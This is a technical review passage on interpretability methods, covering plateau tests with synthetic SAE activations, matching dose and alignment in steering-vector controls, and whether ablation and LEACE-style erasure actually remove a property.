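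x(n) = (1 − n/100)x + (n/100)t

Step 50 is now the midpoint for every target. The two versions together also give a rough estimate of the distance to each type of target. If the steepest change comes at absolute step a and relative step r, then 0.5a equals r/100 of the distance, so the distance is 50a/r. The last column of the table applies this formula to the mean steps. For real activations and random points, it gives about 40, the same figure the study reports directly.

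| Target | KS, absolute steps | KS, relative steps | Mean relative step | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0 | 0 | 51.65 | 40 |
| Random points | 0.44 | 0.62 | 64.89 | 40 |
| Frequency-matched | 0.31 | 0.27 | 57.07 | 44 |
| Cosine-matched | 0.11 | 0.22 | 55.69 | 39 |
| Random latents | 0.39 | 0.19 | 55.25 | 46 |
| Cosine-matched, without the 0.42 constraint | 0.31 | 0.17 | 54.47 | 46 |

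With relative steps, the advantage of cosine matching over frequency matching shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. In absolute steps, the average jump comes at 49.9 for frequency-matched targets and 43.5 for cosine-matched targets. If the frequency-matched targets had been 39 away instead of 44, their average would have been about 44.5. Distance may therefore account for about five of the 6.4 steps between the two averages.

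In the last row, the strongest latent only has to match the original in firing frequency, while the other latents keep their angles to it. The internal geometry is as well matched as before, but the absolute score rises from 0.11 back to 0.31, the same as for frequency matching alone. The good absolute score therefore depended on the constraint that placed the synthetic activation near x. With relative steps, however, dropping that constraint gives the best score of all.

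Giglemiani and colleagues say their results did not change when they built synthetic activations from a real activation other than x, but they give no figures. If so, the constraint may select latents that are close to real activations in general, not only to x. The estimated distances would still differ between the methods.

Distance cannot explain the random points' poor score, because they were as far away as the real activations and their KS distance rose from 0.44 to 0.62 with relative steps. All four types of synthetic activation scored far better, including the one with random latents. So in this test, sums of SAE latents resemble real activations more than normally distributed points do, whether or not the latents' frequencies or angles are matched.

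### A table that contradicts its text

The appendix text contradicts the table on the relative steps. It says that frequency-matched and cosine-matched activations both outperform those made of random latents, and concludes that firing frequency is important in this version of the test. The table shows the reverse, with scores of 0.19 for random latents, 0.22 for cosine matching and 0.27 for frequency matching.

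A single misprint is unlikely to be the cause, because the random latents are also closer than the other two to real activations in mean step (55.25) and standard deviation (8.74, compared with 7.42 for real activations and about 11.3 for the other two). The text may describe an earlier run, or its ranking may come from the absolute steps, where random latents did score worst of the synthetic activations.

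The ranking of the best scores is also uncertain. The frequency-matched activations scored 0.28 in one run with absolute steps and 0.31 in another, so a difference of 0.03 between two methods could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that random latents did about as well as carefully chosen ones than that they did better.

Even a correct set of latents leaves some error, so these scores should not be compared with zero. When the researchers used the SAE's reconstructions of real activations as targets, the KS distance was 0.02 with absolute steps and 0.11 with relative steps. The best synthetic activations scored 0.17, not far above 0.11.

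### Other ways to locate the jump

The step of steepest change can be misleading if a curve is noisy or has several rises, so Giglemiani and colleagues tried two other measures. The first finds the step x at which the ratio

R(x) = ½x·f(x) / (area under f from 0 to x)

is largest, where f is the distance curve. A straight line gives a ratio of 1 throughout, while a curve that stays low and then jumps gives a peak near the jump. The second measure finds the first step at which the slope differs from its initial value by more than 10%. They also repeated the original measure with KL divergence.

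| Measure | Frequency-matched, absolute | Cosine-matched, absolute | Frequency-matched, relative | Cosine-matched, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest change | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Area ratio | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| First change of slope | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Steepest change in KL | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

With relative steps, cosine matching keeps a clear advantage only on the first change of slope. On that measure, the frequency-matched activations scored worse than random points (0.37 against 0.27). Giglemiani and colleagues suggest that the curves for these activations start with a steeper slope, which allows a larger change before it reaches 10%. This is some evidence that angles affect the early part of the curve, but not that they affect the location of the jump, where the area ratio shows almost no difference.

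### Why KL divergence can produce a step

The main analysis avoids KL divergence because its curve looked like a step even when the researchers perturbed the activation in a straight line at the end of the network, just before GPT-2 converts it into next-token scores. No later layers remain to resist the perturbation, so error correction cannot explain the flat part of the curve.

A model with a vocabulary of two tokens shows how this happens. The softmax function turns the tokens' scores, called logits, into probabilities. Suppose the first token's logit starts 4 above the second's, and a perturbation reduces this gap at a constant rate.

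| Lead of the first token | Its probability | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 0 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.07 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.60 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 2.00 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 3.86 |

The first quarter of the path adds 0.07 to the KL divergence and the last quarter adds 1.86, although the logits change by the same amount in each. KL divergence has its minimum where the two distributions are equal, so its slope there is zero and small changes in the logits barely increase it. When the logits move in a straight line, the curve can only bend upwards. These properties explain a flat start and a steep rise, but not a levelling-off at the end.

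Some steps are nevertheless real. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski et al., 2024) measured distances before the softmax while moving from one prompt's activation to another's, using 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts and models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The curves were nearly straight in randomly initialised models and became steeper in the middle as training progressed. If the measure itself had created the steps, they should have appeared in the untrained models too.

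In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim later traced these steps to particular components. Holding the MLP outputs fixed along the path removed the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, but holding the attention outputs fixed changed them little. They also measured the model's output before the softmax.

### The base activation in every direction

Lee and Heimersheim object that a direction of the form target minus x removes the original activation as well as adding the target. Scaling the steps does not answer this objection, but it makes the comparison between targets fairer, because step n now removes n% of x in every case. With absolute steps, a perturbation towards a nearer target removes x faster, which is another way distance can affect the result.

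However, removing x may still cause much of the jump. For perturbations towards real activations, the steepest change came on average at step 52, when about half of x was gone. Giglemiani and colleagues propose that the target's contribution acts as noise on top of x up to about step 30, and that what remains of x acts as noise on top of the target beyond step 70. On this account, the jump happens as the target replaces x as the main component of the activation, and need not involve any special sensitivity to the target's latents.

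A test without this problem would perturb x along the difference between two synthetic activations, both built from unrelated texts, and use the difference between two unrelated real activations as the reference. No published rerun of the matched constructions appears to do this. The results might be quite different, since Lee and Heimersheim found that such perturbations had nearly the same effect whether they came from real activations or covariance-matched points. If that also holds here, the initial gap of 0.45 would mostly disappear, leaving little to explain by matching the latents. Their comparison used KL divergence and a later layer, however, so its result may not hold for this test.

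The most similar later test is the Gemma-2-9B experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, which removes each direction's component along x. But it tests SAE latents only individually and in pairs, so it cannot show whether a set of 20 latents needs particular frequencies or angles.

### Plateaus around synthetic activations

In the second experiment, the researchers swapped the roles, starting from a synthetic activation and perturbing it towards a random point. If the synthetic activation behaves like a real one, it should sit on a plateau, so the output should change little at first. They recorded the step at which the final-layer distance passed 20, again for 1,000 perturbations of each type.

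Real activations had the flattest surroundings. Frequency-matched activations had the steepest, so they did worse than random points as a starting point, though they did better as a target. Cosine-matched activations, which came closest to real activations in the first experiment with absolute steps, were no better than random points here.

The fixed threshold is a weakness. If one type of starting point leads to larger final-layer distances overall, its curves will pass 20 sooner even if they have the same shape as the others. Janiak and colleagues avoid this by dividing each distance by the distance at the end of the path.

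Reconstruction error cannot explain the missing plateaus, because SAE reconstructions of real activations did have them. A reconstruction is a sum of SAE latents with the same number of terms and the same activation values as the synthetic versions, and differs only in which latents it contains. This is the best evidence in the study against the "bag of latents" hypothesis, because swapping in other latents with similar frequencies or angles removes the plateaus.

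Finlayson and colleagues found a related difference in newer models. They moved along a circle passing through two activations and measured how fast the output several layers later changed per degree. Between two real activations, the speed rose to a peak, which indicates that the layers push the two apart. Between two random points with matching mean and covariance, the speed usually had no such peak. The peak's height separated real pairs from random ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.984 in three models. Because every point on the circle has the same length, this measure would be a useful test for synthetic activations made of latents.

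### Inferring a variable's role from a match

If matching a property improves the score, the improvement can be attributed to that property only if nothing else that affects the score changed with it. This is hard to ensure with SAE latents, because changing any property means choosing different latents, which also differ in other ways. For example, two latents with values 3 and 4 add up to a vector of length 5 if they are perpendicular, but 6.1 if their cosine similarity is 0.5. Matching the cosine similarities therefore also changes the length of the synthetic activation and its distance from x.

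Frequency matching raised the KS distance in relative steps from 0.19 to 0.27, but this does not prove that firing frequency is irrelevant, because it may matter only when the latents also tend to fire together. For example, if a real activation contains latents for "golden retriever" and "dog", a frequency-matched replacement might combine "cathedral" with "verb in the past tense". Each latent fires as often as the one it replaced, but the two may never fire together in real text. Giglemiani and colleagues left such co-occurrence for future work.

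One could test whether co-occurrence or firing frequency better explains the plateau by starting from an SAE reconstruction that has one and removing one property at a time. The first version would replace each latent with one that has a different firing frequency but usually fires with the same partners. The second would use replacements that have the same frequencies but rarely fire together. Both versions would need the same number of latents, length and distance from the original. If the plateau survived only in the first version, co-occurrence would be a better explanation than frequency.

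## Matching strength and checking alignment in steering tests

In the tests on synthetic activations, a difference in distance could look like a difference in meaning. Similarly, in steering experiments, one vector may change a model's behaviour more than another only because it is stronger. The angle between the two vectors can also confound the comparison. If the comparison direction points partly the same way as the tested direction, it will share some of its effect, which makes the tested direction look less distinctive than it is.

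### An apparent effect of model size

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested concept steering in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For a concept such as Paris, they computed the direction as the difference in mean activations between sentences about Paris and neutral sentences. They added this direction to the model's activations while it completed neutral prompts, and measured how much more likely words related to Paris became.

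Their initial procedure added the raw direction with the same coefficient in every model, at a fixed relative depth, and scored the probability of the first token. Across five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the raw direction's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's, with no consistent relation to model size, so the same coefficient gave each model a different dose. Under these unequal doses, the effect rose with every step in size, which looks like an ability that emerges with scale.

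The researchers then corrected three choices:

- *Length*: they steered with h′ = h + c‖h‖d, where d has length 1 and ‖h‖ is the length of the activation. At c = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation.
- *Readout*: they measured the change in the log-probability of words for the concept minus the change for a control concept, such as Tokyo for Paris.
- *Layer and strength*: they chose both for each model on some of the 24 concepts and measured the effect on the others.

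Any one of these corrections removed the significant trend. With all three applied, steering still worked in every model, and the effect grew by 0.31 log-probability units per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73).

When Wu and colleagues corrected only the readout, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62. The interval barely includes zero, and the fully corrected slope is no smaller, so these results do not show that the slope fell to zero.

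The main interval is consistent with a moderate increase. Going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters takes about 4.5 doublings, so a slope of 0.73 would add 3.3 units to an effect that averages 12. Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would require three to four times as many concepts or models.

The interval also covers only the variation between concepts, because the researchers resampled concepts but kept the same five models. From the smallest model to the largest, the average effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. An ordinary regression on these five numbers gives almost the same slope, 0.30, but its interval runs from −3.7 to +4.3, so five separately trained models are too few to tell whether the effect depends on model size.

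Other studies have found trends in both directions. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering became less effective as model size increased from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted an exponential curve with three parameters to results from three model sizes, so the fit is not evidence that the decline is exponential. They also set the vector's length from the differences between paired activations, not from the length of the residual stream, so the steering strength relative to the residual stream may have varied between models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports the opposite trend in the Pythia models, where the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23 between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, levelling off after 2.8 billion.

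### Equal length and equal dose

Activations differ in length between layers and models, so scaling a steering vector relative to the length of the residual stream activation makes steering strengths more comparable. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this at every token, so a strength of 0.3 always adds a vector 30% as long as the current activation.

Another option is to measure steering strength in units of the natural difference between two conditions. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) does this for a direction that separates frightening scenes from neutral ones. The difference has a length of 33 to 59, while the activations have lengths of about 244 to 391. A steering vector as long as the activation would therefore be roughly seven times as long as the difference it is meant to reproduce.

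Effective steering vectors can be many times longer than the natural differences between activations. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used prompts with worked examples of a task, such as translating English into Spanish. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. Adding a steering vector to the shuffled version restored much of the correct behaviour, but the vector was 77 times as long as the median difference between the two versions' activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama.

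They measured each vector's effect as a share of the gain from copying in the correct prompt's activations at that layer and all later ones. The full vectors achieved 54% of this gain in Qwen and 82% in Llama. When shortened to the natural length, the vectors achieved 0.7% and 1.7%. The researchers had picked one task and layer per model for a strong steering effect, so these ratios may not be typical.

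When doses are this large, the tested vector should at least be compared with other vectors of the same length. In Llama, four such vectors scored between −32% and 9%, so the tested vector clearly stood out. In Qwen, three of the four scored 61–67%, more than the tested vector, while a random direction scored 18%. Two of those three came from activations on the same task, so they may have carried the same information. The third was the steering vector for a different task, so its high score does count as evidence that the effect isn't specific to the tested vector.

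Steering vectors of equal length can still differ in how strongly they affect the output. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied vectors that favour one answer to a multiple-choice question. They split each vector into a part lying in the few directions that most affect the choice of answer letter, and a remainder. The first part had 15.4% of the squared length but kept 96.3% of the vector's pull towards a particular letter, while the remainder had 84.6% of the squared length and kept 1.0%.

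Conversely, a vector can become longer without becoming more effective. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector changed its effect by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average in two models. A random direction may therefore influence the predictions much less than a steering vector of the same length, as with the isotropic directions in GPT-2. Comparing the two then cannot show whether the steering vector affects the behaviour in particular or affects all predictions more.

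### Matching KL divergence on unrelated prompts

KL divergence measures the dose by how much the vector changes the model's predictions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive how this depends on the direction. Let c be the strength of the steering and v a unit vector. The later layers turn a small change cv into a change of about cJv at the last layer, where J is the matrix of their derivatives. The resulting KL divergence is approximately

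κ ≈ ½c²·vᵀGv, with G = JᵀHJ

where H describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to the final activation. There is no term proportional to c because KL divergence starts with a slope of zero. The number vᵀGv says how disruptive a direction is per unit of length, and it can vary greatly between directions.

Let s be a score for the behaviour of interest and g its gradient, the direction in which s rises fastest. Steering changes the score by about c(v·g). Solving the formula above for c and substituting it gives

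Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·g)/√(vᵀGv)

At a fixed κ, two directions can differ only in the last factor, their effect on the behaviour relative to their effect on predictions in general. If length is fixed instead, a direction can do better simply because its vᵀGv is larger.

Suppose a tested direction has v·g = 2 and vᵀGv = 0.4, and a comparison direction has v·g = 0.1 and vᵀGv = 0.004.

| | Tested direction | Comparison direction |
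|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at length 1 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Change in score at length 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Length needed for a KL divergence of 0.1 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| Change in score at a KL divergence of 0.1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The tested direction is 20 times as effective when the directions are matched by length, but only twice as effective when they are matched by KL divergence. The remaining factor of ten comes from its larger effect on the model's predictions in general.

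The prompts used for matching should be unrelated to the behaviour. On related prompts, a successful vector changes the predictions as intended, so matching there would reduce its strength because it works. Wang and colleagues instead leave the target words out of the calculation. For example, when they steer a model from "run" to "runs", they measure the KL divergence over all tokens outside the verb pairs. In GPT-2 small, standard steering methods caused between 1.4 and 6.5 times as much of this unwanted divergence as their method, for the same change in the target words.

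Matching KL divergence has limits too. The formula holds only for small changes, and the match depends on the chosen prompts and the number of tokens. A direction with little influence on the predictions may also need a length far outside the normal range. In preliminary tests for *SteerCheck*, KL divergence grew with the square of c, but the behavioural effect did not grow in proportion to √κ. A comparison may therefore give different results at different KL divergences.

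### Three families of comparison directions

*SteerCheck* is a test protocol that combines KL matching with three kinds of comparison direction. Its main experiment tests a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. The researchers built the vector by contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the differences between paired activations. Here, each pair consists of the same prompt with a non-sycophantic and a sycophantic answer. On 128 questions, they measured how much the vector raised the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer, expressed as a difference in logits.

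They compared the vector with 320 random draws from each family:

- *Isotropic* directions are spread evenly over the whole activation space.
- *Principal-component* directions are random mixtures of the eight directions along which activations vary most. Like covariance-matched directions, they favour the parts of the space that the model normally uses.
- *Sign-randomised* directions repeat the CAA construction, but reverse each paired difference with probability one half before averaging.

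Before looking at any behavioural results, the researchers adjusted the strength of every direction until its KL divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. The CAA vector raised the preference by 4.23.

| Family | 95th percentile of effects | Draws above CAA | Adjusted p | Standard deviation of cosine with CAA | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
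| Principal-component | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The p-value is the CAA vector's rank among all 321 directions, divided by 321. With no draw above it, the p-value is 1/321, or 0.003, which becomes 0.009 after correcting for three comparisons. With four draws above it, the p-value is 5/321, or 0.016. The researchers had set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, so CAA beat the isotropic and principal-component families but not the sign-randomised one. It would have beaten that family too at the more common threshold of 0.05, or at 0.01 with two fewer draws above it.

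They had also required that CAA not push many individual questions the wrong way, and it failed against all three families. This failure is weak evidence because they had not established how large an effect the condition could detect.

The isotropic directions follow the 1/√d rule and are almost perpendicular to the CAA vector, yet they raised the preference for the non-sycophantic answer by 1.12 on average, 26.5% of the CAA effect. A single random direction can therefore be a misleading control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the only random control direction changed the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths.

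If the CAA vector lay entirely within the eight dimensions of the principal-component family, its cosine with a random direction there would have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.354. The measured standard deviation is 0.338, which implies that about 91% of the vector's squared length lies in this subspace.

### Effect against cosine

Because all 960 draws had the same KL divergence, the researchers could compare their effects at different angles to the CAA vector.

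| Average cosine with CAA | Effect as a share of CAA's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The effect clearly depends on direction, and reversing the CAA vector gave −3.90. But a direction 73 degrees from the CAA vector (cosine 0.30) had nearly three quarters of its effect. The CAA vector's larger effect than isotropic directions therefore does not show that its direction is the only one that matters, or even the best one. The profile mixes the three families, which differ in more than their angles, so it cannot show that the cosine itself causes the difference in effect.

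Whether two directions are close enough to count as the same depends on how reproducible they are. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports emotion directions in a speech model, each built twice, with different speakers each time. The two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, while anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60. A comparison direction with a cosine of 0.60 would be almost as close to the anger direction as a second estimate of anger.

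### Why sign-randomised directions stay aligned

On average, reversing a random half of the differences removes the direction they share, but individual draws keep much of it. *SteerCheck* gives a formula for how much.

Let d₁, …, dₙ be the paired differences and u the unit vector along their mean. Let pᵢ = dᵢ·u be the component of each difference along the mean. A sign-randomised vector is

w = (ε₁d₁ + … + εₙdₙ)/n

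where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its component along u is (ε₁p₁ + … + εₙpₙ)/n. This averages zero, and because the signs are independent, its variance is the sum of the pᵢ² divided by n². Its standard deviation is therefore rms(pᵢ)/√n, where rms is the root mean square. By the same argument, the typical length of w is rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. The cosine is the component divided by the length, so √n cancels:

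standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(pᵢ)/rms(‖dᵢ‖)

Suppose every difference has a component of 3 along the mean direction and a component of 4 perpendicular to it, with the perpendicular components pointing in many different directions. Each difference has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so A = 3/5 = 0.6. With 100 pairs, a sign-randomised vector typically has a component of 0.3 along the mean and a length of 0.5. With 10,000 pairs, these shrink to 0.03 and 0.05, but their ratio is still 0.6. Collecting more pairs therefore shortens the vector without turning it away from the mean, and matching the dose then restores its strength.

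A only approximates the standard deviation of the cosine, because a draw with a large component along the mean is also longer than usual. Correcting for this gives a standard deviation of about 0.51 in the example, and about 22% of draws have a cosine above 0.5. The real vector gave similar results, with A = 0.606 and a measured standard deviation of 0.577. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, A had a correlation of 0.979 with the simulated standard deviation and differed from it by 0.075 on average. The standard deviations ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, though all the models were from two related Qwen series.

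A is high when the differences dᵢ point in similar directions. The average of the pᵢ equals the length of the mean difference, so A cannot be smaller than that length divided by rms(‖dᵢ‖). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that in datasets that steer poorly, the differences tend to point in different directions and cancel out. In the worst of these datasets, the individual differences were on average more than four times as long as the steering vector. In datasets that steer well, the differences are more closely aligned, which raises the minimum for A. The sign-randomised control is therefore likely to overlap most with the best steering vectors.

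### Validity and power

The randomisation test is still valid despite the overlap. Its logic goes back to Ronald Fisher, and *Multiple testing* (2026) illustrates his version with data collected by Charles Darwin. If paired differences are symmetric about zero, reversing the sign of any of them gives equally likely data. Six differences give 2⁶ = 64 versions of the data, so the original should rank first only 1 time in 64. *Randomization Inference* (2024) explains that, if the symmetry holds, such a test controls false positives exactly for any statistic. This includes the effect of a KL-matched steering vector, whatever the cosines between the vectors.

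The overlap reduces what the test can detect. Fisher's test compares sums, and reversing signs makes a sum smaller when the original differences agree. Matching the dose removes that difference in size. If all the paired differences were identical, every sign-randomised vector would point exactly along or against the CAA vector. After matching, about half the draws would equal the CAA vector, so the p-value would be about one half even though the pairs agreed perfectly.

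In *SteerCheck*, CAA was not reliably better than other vectors built from the same pairs. The four draws that beat it pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines to it of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80. The result therefore does not show that CAA is no better than a meaningless direction.

Balancing the signs can reduce the overlap. In later experiments, SteerCheck reversed exactly eight of every 16 differences. If every difference has a component of 3 along the mean, eight positive and eight negative signs cancel it completely. Only the variation in pᵢ within each block remains. However, the original vector has no reversed signs, so it is not one of the balanced arrangements, and the standard proof of exactness does not carry over directly.

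With balanced signs, vectors for switching from English to French passed all the tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which shows that the protocol is not too strict to pass. A vector for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these passes was robust when the researchers allowed for slightly unequal odds within pairs.

### A shuffled control that averages zero

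In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about CAA with a seemingly similar control. The study covers seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It compares 109 combinations of vector, layer and strength with 20 draws from each control family. CAA shifted the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124, compared with 0.001 for the label-shuffled directions.

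Raj swapped the labels in each pair independently with probability one half. Swapping a pair's labels reverses its difference, so the shuffled directions are built the same way as SteerCheck's sign-randomised family, except that Raj matched their length to the CAA vector instead of matching KL divergence.

The average effect of these directions can be near zero even when individual directions align closely with CAA. Each pattern of swaps is as likely as the opposite pattern, which gives the opposite vector. If a draw with a cosine of 0.8 shifts the probability by 0.10, its opposite shifts it by about −0.10, and the two cancel. Even a family containing only the CAA vector and its reverse would average about zero. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes such a null as "a distribution rather than a point", so researchers have to report its spread as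 well as its average.

Raj's averages also combine steering towards a behaviour with steering away from it, counting a shift in the intended direction as positive in both cases. A disturbance that always made one answer more likely would add to the average in one case and subtract from it in the other. Averaging the two could therefore hide an effect like the one SteerCheck found for isotropic directions, where all the draws counted in the same direction.

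The result is different when CAA is compared with the spread of the control directions instead of their average. CAA exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the random directions of equal length in 96% of the 109 combinations, but that of the shuffled directions in only 72.5%, and in 53% of those for Llama 3.1. With 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile lies between the two highest values, so one or two well-aligned draws can determine it. In SteerCheck's sign-randomised family, 4.7% of draws had a cosine of at least 0.9 with CAA. If Raj's draws were similar, about 62% of the sets of 20 would contain at least one draw that closely aligned with CAA.

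The lower rate is therefore expected from overlap alone and does not show that the other 27.5% of vectors lack a specific effect. Raj's third control avoids this problem by matching random directions to CAA's KL divergence on prompts about the other behaviours. CAA exceeded the 97.5th percentile of these directions in 84% of combinations. Matching succeeded for 94.7% of the directions overall but only 82% in Mistral, so the comparison is less complete there.

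The cosine between two vectors predicts steering effects less well when the vectors are for different behaviours. Raj steered with the vector for one behaviour and measured another, for all pairs of behaviours at seven depths. The cosine of the two vectors had a correlation of only 0.29 with the size and sign of the effect, compared with 0.94 among SteerCheck's sign-randomised draws. A comparison direction can therefore have a low cosine with the tested vector and still change the behaviour.

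### What shuffled labels cannot separate

Swapping the labels in a pair reverses every difference between its two members. In SteerCheck's training pairs, the non-sycophantic answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes", so outperforming the sign-randomised directions would not have shown whether the vector represented honesty or the word "No".

Gao and colleagues found this kind of confusion by changing the answer letters after they had built the vector. In the training questions, A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". The vector raised the score of the intended answer over its alternative by 4.63, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. When they reassigned the letters, the pull towards the original letter was still between 3.00 and 4.13, while the pull towards the original meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. The vector's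 effect was therefore clearly larger than that of random vectors, but it was mostly tied to a letter. On a different dataset of moral judgements, vectors built the same way had a stronger pull towards the meaning than towards the letter under all five reassignments.

SteerCheck similarly tests whether its vectors correct false claims or merely contradict the user. It uses two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right, and tests DeepSeek and Qwen with two automatic scores each. In all four cases, the vector made the model favour the correct answer more when the user was wrong. In every case except Qwen on the score for complete answer choices, it also made the model favour the correct answer less when the user was right, which suggests a general tendency to disagree. When people rated freely written answers, DeepSeek stated the correct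 fact 17 percentage points more often to users who were wrong, with no loss for users who were right, while Qwen improved by less than 2 points.

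## Testing whether ablated information is really gone

Ablation removes a direction from an activation. To test whether a model uses a property, researchers often ablate the probe's direction while the model runs and measure how much its task accuracy falls. They take a large drop as evidence that the model needs the property, and a drop near zero as evidence that it does not. Both inferences depend on the ablation having removed the property from the layer. Researchers can check this by training a new probe on the ablated activations, and the new probe often does as well as the old one.

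### What deleting one direction leaves behind

Let ŵ be the probe's direction, with length 1. Ablation replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

In the earlier example, ŵ = (0.8, −0.6, 0). The activation (2, −1, 0.5) has a component of 2.2 along ŵ and becomes (0.24, 0.32, 0.5) after ablation. Every ablated activation has a component of zero along ŵ, so the original probe gives them all the same score, but a different probe may still separate them.

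*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal counterexample. A model stores a binary property y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second coordinate without loss. If later layers read the first coordinate, the model's accuracy collapses even though y is still present. If they read the second, accuracy stays the same even though the model uses y.

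A probe trained with a penalty on large weights would use both copies equally here, and deleting its direction would remove both. Noise makes the problem harder to avoid. Suppose the mean activations of two equally common classes differ by (2, 2), and the coordinates have independent normal noise with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best linear probe gives more weight to the less noisy coordinate, with weights proportional to (2, 0.5), and is right 87% of the time. Deleting its direction leaves part of the difference between the means, so a new probe is still right 65% of the time. Deleting the direction (1, 1), along which the means differ, would reduce any probe to chance accuracy.

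### Iterative nullspace projection and amnesic probing

Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, removes the directions that the probe uses, and repeats both steps on what remains until no linear probe beats the majority baseline. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether BERT uses a given property to predict words. They erased the property from BERT's final activations and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

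They added two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, because losing dimensions can do damage whatever they contain. The second restores the erased label by attaching a 32-number vector for the correct value of the property to each activation and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the label is enough to make up for what the erasure destroyed; otherwise, the erasure also removed something else.

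The table shows the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly. Without any intervention, it predicted 94%.

| Erased property | Directions removed | After erasure | Random directions | Label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
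| Start of phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Erasing part of speech did far more damage than random deletion, which is good evidence that the model uses it. Probes could also predict phrase boundaries with 83–85% accuracy, against a majority baseline of about 59%, yet erasing them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from erasing them.

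Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations matter for word prediction, but the controls give this little support. INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random deletion on that scale did nearly as much damage. When they repeated the experiment with the target words masked, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.67% after either erasure or random deletion. The restored scores also need some caution, because attaching the label and retraining raised accuracy by three to four points even without an erasure.

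### Erasure with a formula

INLP can remove more than it needs to. In the two-dimensional example it would delete both dimensions, and with them everything else the activation contained. *LEACE* (2023) instead calculates the smallest change that removes all correlation between the activations and the label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the formula as

r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

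where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations. The factor Σ^(−1/2) whitens the activations, so that all directions have equal variance, P picks out the part that correlates with the label, and Σ^(1/2) reverses the whitening. For a property with two values, this amounts to scoring the activation along the best probe's direction and then subtracting along the difference between the class means. Single-direction ablation uses the probe's direction for both steps.

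The two directions are the same if the activations are whitened. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting the concept's direction is then a special case of LEACE, so one direction can be enough. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reran amnesic probing and found that LEACE and deleting the differences between class means both passed the control for lost information in two settings, but INLP did not.

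LEACE guarantees only that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activation. Suppose the activation is −1 or 1 equally often in one class and always 0 in the other. Both classes have mean 0, so the guarantee holds, but a probe that can compute the absolute value separates them perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore also tests its erased representations with nonlinear probes.

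### Refitting the probe

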